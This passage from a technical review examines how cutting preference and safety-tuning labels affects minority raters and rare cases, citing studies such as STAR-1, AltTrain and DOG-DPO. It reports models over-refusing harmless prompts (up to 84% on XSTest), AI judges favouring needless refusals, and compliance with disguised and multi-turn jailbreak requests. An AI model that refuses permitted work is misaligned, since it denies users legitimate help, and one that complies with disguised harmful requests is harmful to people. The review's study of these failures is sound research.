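Whether this loss matters depends on what the dissenting labels represent. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual labels behind HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four raters each. They counted a pair as disputed if raters preferred different responses, unless all the preferences were slight. They found disputes in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs.

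The researchers then read samples of disputed pairs and classified the causes, allowing more than one per dispute. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in the responses, which raters may miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% and 24%. More than 75% of disputes involved individual taste or an ambiguous prompt. Classifying the causes takes judgment, and the researchers agreed with one another only moderately (0.59 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement).

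A reward model should ideally give two responses similar scores when people disagree about which is better, but Zhang and colleagues found that standard ones usually don't. They trained one model on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, which run from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on the better response, 1.22 when they disagreed, and 0.86 when most saw a tie. The average gap was 1.34 when raters had strong preferences in opposite directions. Training on every individual rating shrank the gaps, but they were no better at distinguishing disputed pairs from agreed ones.

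In these experiments, a small reward gap was slightly worse than chance at identifying disputed pairs, so a selection rule that keeps pairs with large gaps would not necessarily avoid disputed ones. But it could remove the minority's labels on those pairs, because labels that go against the scoring model's choice have negative gaps.

Win rates are unlikely to reveal the loss, because AI judges too usually pick a winner even when raters disagree. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner for 74% of disputed pairs and 73% of pairs on which raters agreed.

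Comparing two answers also forces raters to name a winner when they would accept either. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark each answer as acceptable or not. Three randomly assigned people read three AI answers to each of 107 prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work. On 85 of the prompts (79%), two or more answers were acceptable to at least two of the three people. A dataset that records one winner per prompt would lose the others. For instance, Malaysia's independence can be dated from 1957, when Malaya became independent, or from 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

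The 79% is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if each had accepted answers independently at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more accepted answers. The figure shows that people often find several answers acceptable, and their written reasons show that some of the losing answers made good sense locally. It doesn't show that different groups wanted different answers, which the study was too small to test, with only one participant in some age bands.

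### When filtering helps everyone

Some disagreement is noise, and removing it can help minority users too. Suppose everyone wants the same answer, but each rater has a 20% chance of choosing the wrong one by accident. Requiring three raters to agree cuts the share of wrong labels from 20% to 1.5%, and all users get a better model. The labels would look the same as in the earlier example, where the filter removed the preferences of a fifth of the population.

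Large-scale results support careful curation in general. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated pairs barely improved the reward model, but 290,000 pairs from a curated mixture, 1.8% of the total, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. These results are for overall performance, so it is unclear whether minority users also benefited.

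Differences in preference are easier to tell from errors when raters show their reasons. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 social media posts. Three raters labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and highlighted words to justify their choice. On posts that split raters between "hateful" and "offensive", 58% of the pairs of raters who chose different labels highlighted mostly the same words. This suggests that they noticed the same things but had different thresholds for calling a post hateful. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out noise with three raters per post.

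They also trained a classifier on the majority votes. Its overall accuracy was 69%, but it was right about 80% of the time on posts with unanimous labels and 58% on disputed ones. Part of this gap must come from the test itself, since the "right" answer for most disputed posts is the label that won a two-to-one vote. Training on the full split of votes instead of the winner made no significant difference, so preserving disagreement in the labels does not guarantee that a model will handle it better.

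A team can partly separate preferences from labeling mistakes by recording who gave each label. If the 20% of labels that favor the brief answer are random mistakes, a rater who chose it once will choose the brief answer about 20% of the time on the next similar pair. If those labels reflect a stable preference, the same rater will choose it nearly every time. A team can't run this test on a dataset that stores only combined votes. Halpern and colleagues point out that infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences could produce the same vote shares.

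### More items or more raters

With a fixed budget, a team can label more items or have more people label each one. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, describe Google simulations of this choice for test data, based on real ratings of toxicity, safety and offensiveness. Researchers typically use one to five raters per item, but in the simulations, a reliable comparison between two models often required more than ten.

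The best way to split a labeling budget between items and raters depended on the purpose. Adding items generally helped more when measuring how often a model matches the majority vote, but capturing the range of opinion required more raters. About 1,000 labels could be enough with the right split, while the wrong split could give unreliable results even with a larger budget.

When labels are limited, collecting training data involves a similar choice between covering rare requests and covering users with minority preferences. The table shows three ways to allocate 1,000 labels when 20% of raters hold a minority view and 1% of requests are of a particular rare type.

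| Raters per item | Items | Chance that an item gets a minority label | Chance that no item is of the rare kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20% | Under 0.01% |
| 3 | 333 | 49% | 4% |
| 10 | 100 | 89% | 37% |

With 10,000 labels, the team could have ten raters label each of 1,000 items and get the better figure in both columns. If it has only 1,000 labels, it must either accept a real risk of missing the rare request or learn very little about who disagrees.

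The expected number of minority labels is 200 in every row. Having more raters lets the team see which items are disputed, but only if it keeps the individual labels. If it takes a majority vote instead, the minority wins less often as raters are added. A 20% minority wins 10.4% of votes among three raters but less than 1% among ten.

The number of raters also matters, separately from the number of labels. Suppose 5% of a population holds some view and a team recruits 20 raters at random, about as many as worked on *Skywork-Reward-V2*. There is a 36% chance that none of the 20 holds that view, and collecting more labels from the same raters won't add the missing view.

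Having few raters per item distorts the measurement of group differences as well. Suppose a model predicts that a share $\hat p$ of people will prefer a response, the true share is $p$, and a test checks the prediction against $n$ raters. The expected squared error is

$$(\hat p-p)^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

Halpern and colleagues note that this makes the measured error a biased estimate of the true error. A perfect prediction of 20% would have a measured error of 0.053 with three raters and 0.016 with ten, so a group with fewer raters per item can look worse served than it is.

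*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found a related problem when it compared AI judges with ratings from demographic groups. Many items had only one Black or Asian rater. The gaps between groups shrank when the comparison used one random rater per group for every item. For base models, which have had no instruction tuning, most of the original gap came from differences in the number of raters. For instruction-tuned models, the racial gaps shrank but did not disappear.

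### Experiments that reduce labels or raters

van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, come closest to testing how fewer labels affect individual raters. One of their datasets, DICES, contains 990 conversations with a chatbot, and an average of 73 people judged whether each one was safe. The researchers trained a small classifier on a growing number of these judgments. They then measured how well it predicted each person's judgments, using an accuracy-like score from 0 to 100, and averaged the scores of the worst-served 10% of raters.

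This average was 12.3 when the classifier trained on all the judgments and 16.7 when it trained on about 63% of them, from randomly chosen raters. The researchers also tried choosing raters deliberately, for instance by picking the person whose earlier conversations were least like the new one. These methods scored between 15.5 and 18.4 and used a similar share of the judgments. In this experiment, training on fewer judgments did not hurt the worst-served raters, and the method of choosing raters made only a small difference.

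The reduced dataset still had about 46 judgments per conversation, many times more than a typical preference dataset. The researchers also picked each method's stopping point by its performance on held-out data, which may account for some of the gain. Results on their other datasets were less clear. On tweets about care for others, the methods that chose individual raters saved less than 6% of the labels, and their scores for the worst-served raters were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than with the full dataset. On comments that raters judged for dehumanizing language, every method, including training on all the data, scored zero for the worst-served raters. *ACTOR* (2023), which gives each rater a separate output in the model, matched full training with about 30% of the annotation budget, but this was a comparison of overall performance.

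Ali and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate 1,761 AI responses to prompts related to gender, with about three people rating each response. They then trained seven language models with DPO on the toxicity ratings, combining the ratings in five ways. An AI judge scored the models' toxicity from 0 to 1.

| Ratings used for training | Average reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
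| All individual ratings | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater per response | 0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | 0.039 |

Using one rater per response instead of about three reduced the benefit by 0.096 because there were fewer labels. Majority voting also leaves one label per response, and it did about as well as using one rater. The agreement filter did far worse than either. Raters disagreed on roughly 85% of the responses, so the filter kept only about 260. There was no random subset of 260 responses for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from which responses the filter kept and how much from having less data. The outcome is also an average, so it does not show whose preferences the models followed.

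In a separate experiment, Ali and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. A selection rule that changed the mix of raters could therefore change a model's behavior, even if the number of labels stayed the same. Raters within each group also disagreed a lot with each other, so demographic groups are only a rough guide to who holds a minority preference.

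None of these experiments isolates the effect of fewer preference labels on how well a language model serves minority users. A direct test could use PRISM, a preference dataset that, according to Chua and colleagues, covers 1,500 participants from 75 countries. A researcher would set aside some raters from each group for testing, then train models on all the remaining labels, on a random tenth, and on a tenth chosen by reward gap. The random tenth could be drawn in two ways, by taking fewer labels from every remaining rater or by taking every label from a tenth of them. Comparing the two would show whether minority users lose more when a team collects fewer labels from each person or when it asks fewer people.

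## Safety edge cases

Several teams report that 1,000 examples or fewer can teach a model to refuse nearly all the harmful requests in some standard tests. Most of these results come from reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Open reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 comply with many harmful requests before they receive safety training. In the main studies, this training was supervised fine-tuning on single answers, without preference pairs.

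### A thousand examples or fewer

*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates to leave 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, such as self-harm, privacy and criminal behavior. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote a chain of thought and an answer for each request, following a written policy for its category. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning, and only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three.

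The researchers gave each example a discard score so they could cut these to 1,000 without losing the smaller categories. If $p_s$ is the share of examples from the same source and $p_c$ the share in the same category, the score is $p_s\,p_c$ when both shares are at least average, and zero otherwise. They removed the example with the highest score, recalculated and repeated. An example whose source supplies 30% of the data and whose category supplies 25% scores 0.075. Any example from a category with a below-average share scores zero, however common its source. The final 1,000 are more evenly spread than the original 41,000, but they are still uneven because the rule can't restore a category that the quality filter has nearly emptied.

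Training on STAR-1 reduced the average rate of unsafe responses across five models and four test sets from 46% to 6%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 54.6% to 6.7%. The same model trained on SafeChain, an earlier safety dataset of 40,000 examples, gave unsafe responses 29.4% of the time. But that comparison doesn't include a model trained on all 41,000 of the STAR-1 team's examples or on a random 1,000 of them, so we can't separate the effect of selection from the effect of better-written answers.

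Careful selection of training examples may not be necessary. *R1-ACT* (In, Kim et al., 2025) drew 900 harmful and 100 benign requests at random from SafeChain and rewrote the reasoning. Each new chain of thought contains a restatement of the request and a one-sentence judgment of whether it is harmful, then either stops or continues to a solution. On three test sets, the 7-billion-parameter model complied with 79.1% of harmful requests before training, 22.3% after training on STAR-1, and 17.1% after training on these 1,000 examples.

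*Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) used only 700 examples, chosen from a pool of 40,000. The table shows how often two models gave harmful responses on two test sets. JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful requests, and the version of WildJailbreak used here contains disguised harmful requests.

| Training data | JailbreakBench, 8B | JailbreakBench, 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B | WildJailbreak, 7B |
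|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Selected 700 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The researchers call the selected subset's safety comparable to that of the full dataset. Training on the subset removes most of the harm with 98.3% less data, but the remaining failures are two to six times as common as with the full dataset. The benchmark comparison doesn't include a random subset of 700 examples, so we can't tell whether the selection rule or the smaller amount of data caused the extra failures.

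### Why so few can be enough

The R1-ACT and refusal-cliff studies suggest that the models could already recognize harmful requests. The R1-ACT study found that reasoning models could tell 50 harmful requests from 50 benign ones about as well as ordinary chat models could. Asking the 7-billion-parameter model to decide whether a request was harmful before responding reduced its compliance with harmful ones from 80.2% to 54.6% without any training.

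Yin and colleagues looked inside the models. They trained a small classifier to estimate, from a model's internal state at each word, how likely it was to refuse. In poorly aligned models, this refusal score rose during the chain of thought, stayed high, and then dropped sharply just before the answer. They call the drop a refusal cliff. Their selection rule measures its height for each training example,

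$$\text{MS}=I-I',$$

where $I$ is the refusal score on the plateau and $I'$ the score at the end, and keeps the examples with the largest drops.

This account is consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis. If training mostly teaches a model to act on what it already recognizes, a small dataset should help less with harms the model does not recognize. The cliff rule would make this worse because it keeps requests whose scores drop sharply from the plateau to the end. Suppose a familiar kind of dangerous request drops from 0.9 to 0.2, while an unfamiliar kind drops from 0.2 to 0.1. The rule would keep the familiar kind and discard the one the model most needs to learn. Harmless requests would usually score near zero too, so a developer who applied the rule to a mixed dataset would have to add them back.

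### What a low average can hide

The team behind R1-ACT later tested a nearly identical method, AltTrain, on more kinds of attack. These are the results that In, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, report for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training data | StrongREJECT (direct requests) | WildJailbreak (disguised requests) | Average of six test sets | Over-refusal |
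|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 91.6% | 82.2% | 0% |
| SafeChain, 40,000 | 71.6% | 80.0% | 70.3% | 0.8% |
| SafeChain, 1,000 | 67.7% | 80.8% | 71.3% | 0.4% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 | 9.0% | 52.4% | 21.3% | 30.0% |
| AltTrain, 1,000 | 6.4% | 36.8% | 14.3% | 31.6% |

Cutting SafeChain from 40,000 examples to 1,000 made almost no difference because the full dataset hardly worked either. AltTrain takes its requests from the same dataset, so most of its advantage must come from the rewritten reasoning.

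The STAR-1 model is clearly weaker against disguised requests than the averages suggest. It complied with more than half of them, compared with about one in eleven direct requests. Wang and colleagues also drew 250 prompts from WildJailbreak but found unsafe responses to only 12.4% of them. Much of this difference probably comes from how the responses were judged. Wang and colleagues used a classifier to detect unsafe content, while the later study had several language models vote on whether the response complied. A model can comply with a disguised request and still write something fairly tame. However, the votes agreed well with human annotations, so the 12.4% figure may overstate the model's safety.

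Results by type of harm are harder to find than results by type of attack. The main tables in the STAR-1, R1-ACT and refusal-cliff studies give one rate per test set. JailbreakBench has 100 requests across ten categories of harm, with about ten requests in each. The 7-billion-parameter STAR-1 model gave unsafe responses to two of the 100. If both were in the same category, the failure rate there would be about 20%. Even ten safe responses out of ten would only rule out failure rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence.

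These tests also provide little evidence about how models handle harms that are missing from the training data. Wang and colleagues based their eight categories partly on OpenAI's usage policies, and JailbreakBench chose its requests with reference to the same policies. Wang and colleagues removed training examples that closely resembled test questions, so the model had to handle new wording. But to test a new kind of harm, they would have had to leave a whole category, such as self-harm, out of the training data and then measure the model's responses to it.

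The researchers also did not train on requests whose harmfulness is disputed. GPT-4o labeled requests that fit none of the eight categories as "Other", and these included politically controversial topics that countries treat differently. The researchers left this group out because they wanted only requests people generally agree are harmful. This makes the training signal cleaner but removes some of the cases closest to the boundary between harmful and harmless requests.

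Some testing has covered long conversations. One automated test, used by In and colleagues, opens with a harmless question and moves toward a harmful goal over several turns. The untrained models gave harmful responses in 52.5% of cases, compared with 32.5% after training on SafeChain, 22.5% on STAR-1 and 15% on AltTrain. The ranking matches the single-turn results, so the benefit of small datasets does carry over to longer conversations. But all four rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test of only 40 conversations per method, and then only three conversations would separate STAR-1 from AltTrain.

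There is less evidence on other languages. Wang and colleagues' WildChat test used only single-turn English conversations, and the R1-ACT study used only English instructions. The 2026 paper describes AltTrain as working in multilingual settings, but its evidence is a Chinese exam that tests knowledge rather than refusal. The score on that exam fell slightly, from 61.8% to 60.5%. Shen and colleagues found that models give more unsafe answers in languages with little text online, which is a good reason to test refusal in those languages directly.

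### Over-refusal and the number of harmless examples

Researchers usually measure over-refusal with XSTest, which includes 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. The 7-billion-parameter R1-ACT model refused one of them, the earlier question about killing a Python process. It complied with 69.6% of the safe prompts, down from 99.6% before training.

Without the 100 benign training examples, it would have done far worse. In and colleagues varied their number in AltTrain and measured both kinds of error:

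| Benign examples | Harmful responses, 7B | Over-refusal, 7B | Harmful responses, 8B | Over-refusal, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 84.4% | 1.6% | 84.8% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 78.0% | 2.1% | 52.0% |
| 50 | 11.2% | 51.6% | 3.7% | 25.2% |
| 100 | 14.3% | 31.6% | 4.8% | 14.0% |
| 500 | 73.4% | 2.0% | 73.8% | 0.8% |

A developer who looked only at harmful responses would choose a dataset with no benign examples and get a model that refuses five out of six harmless questions that contain alarming words. A general chat benchmark might not reveal this, since most of its questions are far from the boundary between harmless and harmful requests.

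The dataset's size matters as well as its balance. The 7-billion-parameter model refused 31.6% of the safe prompts when trained on 1,000 AltTrain examples and 2.4% when trained on 3,000. Its rate of harmful responses changed much less, from 14.3% to 10.4%. For the 8-billion-parameter model, over-refusal fell from 14.0% to 2.4% while harmful responses stayed just under 5%. Because In and colleagues chose the 1,000 examples at random, a selection rule can't explain the difference.

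This is unusually direct evidence that having fewer labels can damage behavior in the tail while barely changing the main safety score. In and colleagues suggest that a larger dataset shows the model more varied harmful and benign requests, which helps it judge where the boundary between them lies. If a tenth of the examples were benign at both sizes, the model saw 300 harmless requests instead of 100. That increase alone could explain much of the improvement, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more varied ones.

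Wang and colleagues nearly doubled the size of the STAR-1 dataset by adding harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. GPT-4o rewrote each harmful request as a benign one, DeepSeek-R1 answered it, and a filter kept 915 of the results. Adding these examples reduced over-refusal from 31.1% to 21.9%, averaged over two models, but raised the rate of unsafe responses from 6.0% to 9.7%.

### Sampling from every category

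Some methods choose examples to cover many kinds of harm. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) studied the common problem of models becoming less safe when fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 such instructions and added 50 to 1,000 safety examples from a pool of 2,483.

Their behavior-aware sampling has three steps:

1. A language model assigns each safety example to one or more categories of harm.
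2. A classifier sorts the examples by whether the request is harmful and whether the response refuses it. The method keeps only refusals of harmful requests, which had worked best in a preliminary test.
3. The method draws equal numbers at random from each category.

The researchers scored responses to 700 harmful prompts from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful). Without safety examples, the average was 2.37.

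| Safety examples added | Random | Equal numbers per category | Equal numbers, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

At 150 examples, balancing the categories accounts for a little over half of the gain over random selection, and keeping only refusals accounts for the rest. At 500, the gain nearly disappears. This pattern may arise partly because random selection can miss a category. A category that makes up 2% of the pool has a 36% chance of being absent from 50 random examples and a 5% chance of being absent from 150, but it is almost certain to appear among 500. At 50, there may be too few examples from any category to teach the model much.

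A variant that chose the most typical refusals in each category was less reliable. At 350 examples, it scored 0.90, compared with 0.75 for random selection (lower is better). Each size had only one run, so this may be chance, but training on typical cases could also leave the model unprepared for unusual ones.

Over-refusal rose as Pham and colleagues added more safety examples, the reverse of what happened with AltTrain. This is most likely because their added examples were mainly refusals, while AltTrain's included harmless requests. The 20,000 ordinary instructions did not prevent the rise, which suggests that harmless examples help most when they resemble harmful ones.

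The 700 prompts cover 14 categories, but the reported scores are averages over all the prompts. If the prompts are evenly divided, a 2-point rise in one category would add only 0.14 points to the average. Balanced sampling makes such a failure less likely, but these scores can't show whether it happened.

### Treating preference pairs as directions

Labeled categories aren't always available, and different datasets may cover different risks. *DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) selects preference pairs from several datasets without using category labels. It combined five safety datasets totaling 259,000 pairs. The largest supplied about half the pairs, and a small one covering hate and self-harm supplied 2.2%.

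The method represents each pair by a direction. It runs both responses through a language model, averages the internal activations for each and subtracts one average from the other:

$$z=h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l).$$

Training on two pairs that point the same way should have much the same effect on the model. The method then finds the 50 main directions in the largest dataset and uses them as shared axes. For every other dataset, it finds the main directions and removes whatever the shared axes already explain. The residual directions are meant to represent risks that the largest dataset doesn't capture.

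Each pair gets a list of features, $\phi$, that measures how far it extends along the shared axes and its own dataset's residual directions. The length of this list is the pair's strength, $q$. To compare pairs, the method builds a matrix with entries

$$L_{ij}=q_iq_jK_{ij},\qquad K_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\phi_i-\phi_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $K_{ij}$ is 1 for identical features and close to 0 for very different ones. It builds the subset one pair at a time, mainly by choosing the pair that most increases $\log\det L$, with a small bonus for strength. For two pairs of strength 1, the determinant is $1-K^2$. That is 0.96 if their similarity is 0.2 but only about 0.10 if it is 0.95, so the method avoids near-duplicates.

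The models were trained with DPO on 30,000 pairs, or 11.6% of the total. The harmful rate below is the average over four sets of attacks, and over-refusal is measured on XSTest.

| Training data | Harmful, Llama-3.2-3B | Over-refusal, Llama-3.2-3B | Harmful, Gemma-3-1B | Over-refusal, Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 12.8% | 38.5% | 21.8% |
| All 259,000 pairs | 2.3% | 16.3% | 25.6% | 25.0% |
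| Random 30,000 | 18.9% | 16.0% | 30.8% | 24.4% |
| DOG-DPO, 30,000 | 3.4% | 15.7% | 22.8% | 22.3% |

For Llama, training on fewer pairs chosen at random raised the harmful rate by 16.6 points, and choosing them with DOG-DPO instead removed 15.4 points of that increase. Gemma did better with the selected subset than with the full dataset. The differences in over-refusal between the trained models are about as large as chance would produce with 250 prompts, but the gain in safety did not come from refusing more harmless questions.

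Selective DPO, which discards the most difficult pairs, reduced an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's harmful responses to zero on three sets of attacks, but the model also refused 39% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak.

It is less clear that DOG-DPO keeps the risks found in only one dataset. To limit the influence of noisy examples, the method multiplies each pair's residual features by a typicality weight, $e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ measures how far the pair is from its dataset's average. With ten residual directions, the average $d^2$ is 10, which gives a weight of 0.7%. An unusual pair with twice that value gets a weight of 0.005%, about 150 times smaller. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the weight pushes most pairs' residual scores toward zero.

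When the researchers ranked pairs by strength alone, the harmful rate on WildJailbreak rose from 10.5% to 25.5%, so much of the gain may come from avoiding near-duplicates. Their attack results are averages over many kinds of harm, so they don't show whether the model handles self-harm requests better than it would after random selection. The method looks for what is distinctive about each dataset, so it doesn't specifically protect against a rare risk inside the largest one.

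### Expert labels at the boundary

Another way to reduce labeling is to collect labels only for borderline cases. Google Research (2025) described such a system for recognizing unsafe ads. According to a blog summary by joejoe1313 (2025), *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, experts label examples near the model's decision boundary, developers fine-tune the model on those labels, and the system searches for new disagreements. After five or six rounds, about 250 to 450 expert labels had replaced roughly 100,000 from crowdworkers. For a model with 3.25 billion parameters, agreement with the experts was 55% to 65% higher.

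That comparison changes both who wrote the labels and which ads they labeled, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing borderline cases. Random ads labeled by the same experts would be the relevant baseline.

The reported measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. An overall kappa can conceal a complete failure on one type of violation. Suppose experts mark 100 of 1,000 ads as unsafe, and five of those belong to a rare type. A model that catches 90 of the other 95, misses all five rare ones and raises ten false alarms has a kappa of 0.89. If it caught all five, its kappa would be 0.92. Only a score for each type of violation would make the difference obvious.

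Boundary sampling can also miss a type of violation that nobody knows about. For example, a classifier may have learned to spot miracle cures and fake prizes when criminals begin to place ads that look like ordinary job offers but recruit people to move stolen money. The classifier might give these ads a 2% chance of being unsafe because they resemble thousands of legitimate ones. If experts review only ads with a probability between 30% and 70%, they will see none of the new ones. More rounds of sampling won't necessarily help, because each round selects ads the classifier is unsure about, and it rates these as almost certainly safe.

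## Ways to spend a small label budget without neglecting the tail

A team can protect the tail when it chooses which labels to buy, by using minimum quotas, diversity rules and targeted human labels. It can also protect the tail in training, by using objectives that favor the worst-served group to change how much each label counts.

### Minimum quotas

The simplest protection is to reserve a minimum number of labels for each group that matters. Suppose a team can afford 6,000 labels and 2% of requests are about COBOL. A random sample would include about 120 COBOL labels. If the team sets a quota of 600, the labels for all other requests fall from 5,880 to 5,400. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of labels, so the two changes are

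$$\sqrt{\frac{600}{120}}\approx 2.24\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{5{,}880}{5{,}400}}\approx 1.04.$$

The standard error for COBOL requests falls by a factor of about 2.2, while the error for other requests rises by about 4%. If the team is estimating how often people prefer one style of answer, and the true figure is near 50%, the standard error drops from 4.6 to 2.0 percentage points for COBOL requests and rises from 0.65 to 0.68 percentage points for other requests.

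This tradeoff gets worse as the number of groups grows. Five groups of this size would take 3,000 labels and raise the standard error for the remaining 90% of requests by 34%, and ten would use up the whole budget.

The team also has to find the rare cases. If 2% of requests are about COBOL, it would need to sort through about 30,000 to collect 600. A classifier can cheaply sort requests by topic, but it can't identify minority preferences from the request alone, so a quota for them requires information about the raters.

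Quotas change the balance of training as well as its precision. COBOL now supplies 10% of the terms in the DPO loss. A team can restore the original balance by multiplying the loss on each COBOL pair by 0.2 and on every other pair by 1.09, and the model will still see more varied COBOL examples. Quotas can also be unequal. DRoP, for example, sets them according to each class's error rate.

Quotas leave fewer labels for groups that nobody has named. For an unnamed kind of request that occurs once in 10,000, the COBOL quota raises the chance of getting no labels from 55% to 58%, and five such quotas raise it to 72%.

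### Diversity

A diversity rule tries to cover the data without naming any groups. Fahrbach, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *GIST*, proposed an algorithm that balances the usefulness of the chosen examples against the distance between them. Google described it for a wider audience in January 2026. It looks for a subset $S$ of at most $k$ examples that maximizes

$$g(S)+\min_{u,v\in S,\;u\neq v}\text{dist}(u,v).$$

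The first term, $g(S)$, measures the subset's usefulness. Adding an example must never lower it, and the same example must add no more to a large subset than to a smaller one inside it. The second term measures diversity as the distance between the two closest examples in the subset, usually between their embeddings, so a single near-duplicate reduces it to almost zero.

GIST works as follows:

1. Build a first subset by repeatedly adding the most useful example, ignoring distance. Keep the two most distant examples as an alternative.
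2. Pick a minimum distance $d$. Repeatedly add the most useful example that is at least $d$ away from all those already chosen, until the budget runs out or no example qualifies.
3. Repeat step 2 for a range of distances.
4. Return the subset with the highest total.

Fahrbach and colleagues proved that this total is at least half of the best possible total, minus an error the user can make as small as desired. If usefulness is a sum over examples, the guarantee rises to two-thirds. In the general case, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 56% of the best total unless P = NP.

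The guarantee covers the value of the formula, not the accuracy of a model trained on the subset. It also doesn't ensure that the subset includes any particular group. If COBOL examples account for 2% of the total usefulness, a subset can leave them all out and still be far above half of the optimum.

GIST is not guaranteed to cover every region of the data. An older method, $k$-center, chooses examples to keep every other example close to a chosen one, but Fahrbach and colleagues dropped this requirement because outliers can make the results unstable. If step 2 ends because no example qualifies, every omitted example is within $d$ of a chosen one. But if the budget runs out first, which is more likely when it is small, whole regions may have no chosen examples.

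The team tested GIST on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. It trained a first model on a random 10% of the images and used that model's uncertainty to measure how useful each image was. A final model trained on 30% of the images had an accuracy of 67.2% with GIST, 66.7% with $k$-center and 66.3% with random selection. At 50%, the figures were 73.1%, 73.1% and 71.1%. These are averages over all 1,000 classes, so they don't show accuracy on the worst class.

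*Introducing GIST* (Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach, 2026) presents the method for ordinary training, not fine-tuning, so its value for preference data is untested. The main difficulty with preference data is the embedding. At the bank that wants transfers above $5,000 passed to staff, requests to transfer $4,900 and $5,100 are almost identical as text but need different responses. If GIST chooses one, its distance rule will probably exclude the other. Conversely, a poem about a goldfish and one about a steam engine may be far apart in the embedding space, even though a model needs the same skill to write both.

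The problem is even clearer for minority preferences. Two users can see the same question and the same two answers and choose differently. If the embedding represents only the text, their two examples have a distance of zero, and the rule treats the second label as a duplicate.

### Human labels where the AI is probably wrong

Another option is to let an AI model label everything and have people correct its mistakes. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used a reward model to find the likely mistakes:

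1. A general-purpose language model labels every pair, following written instructions and a few examples.
2. The team trains a reward model on these labels and computes each pair's reward gap, taking the AI's choice as the preferred response.
3. It ranks the pairs by gap. It trusts the labels with the largest gaps and treats those with the smallest or negative gaps as doubtful. Two sharp bends in the ranked curve give rough boundaries.
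4. It reverses the labels with the most negative gaps automatically. People then label the pairs that come next in the ranking.
5. It trains a new reward model on the human labels, repeated several times to give them more weight, and on the trusted AI labels. Then it returns to step 2.
6. After the last round, the reward model labels the whole dataset for DPO.

The team ran the rounds on a random quarter of each dataset, which worked better than using all of it. People labeled 6% of a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness and 7% of a dataset of Reddit summaries. On test pairs, GPT-4o agreed with human labels 74.7% of the time for conversations and 78.8% for summaries. The reward model reached 89.6% for conversations and 88.0% for summaries.

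The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the DPO-trained model's answers to those of the model before DPO.

| Labels used for DPO | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, plus randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF beat even full human labeling, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its cleaner data. But the comparison with random human labels doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing the right pairs, because RLTHF also relabeled the entire dataset with its final reward model, while the random baseline only replaced some AI labels with human ones. How the researchers handled the labels also mattered a lot. When they neither repeated the human labels nor left out doubtful AI ones, five rounds raised accuracy on conversations from 75.0% to only 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for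 the full method.

#### Confident mistakes

The reward model learns from the AI's labels, so it also learns the AI's consistent mistakes. Suppose the AI judge prefers a refusal whenever a harmless question contains an alarming verb. The reward model will learn to score those refusals highly. The gap will be large and positive, so no person will see the pair.

RLTHF checks the trusted region, but it uses less than 0.1% of the data to do so, or fewer than 60 of 60,000 pairs. If 1% of the trusted pairs had this error, a sample of 60 would have a 55% chance of containing none of them. With one error in the sample, the measured agreement would still be 98%.

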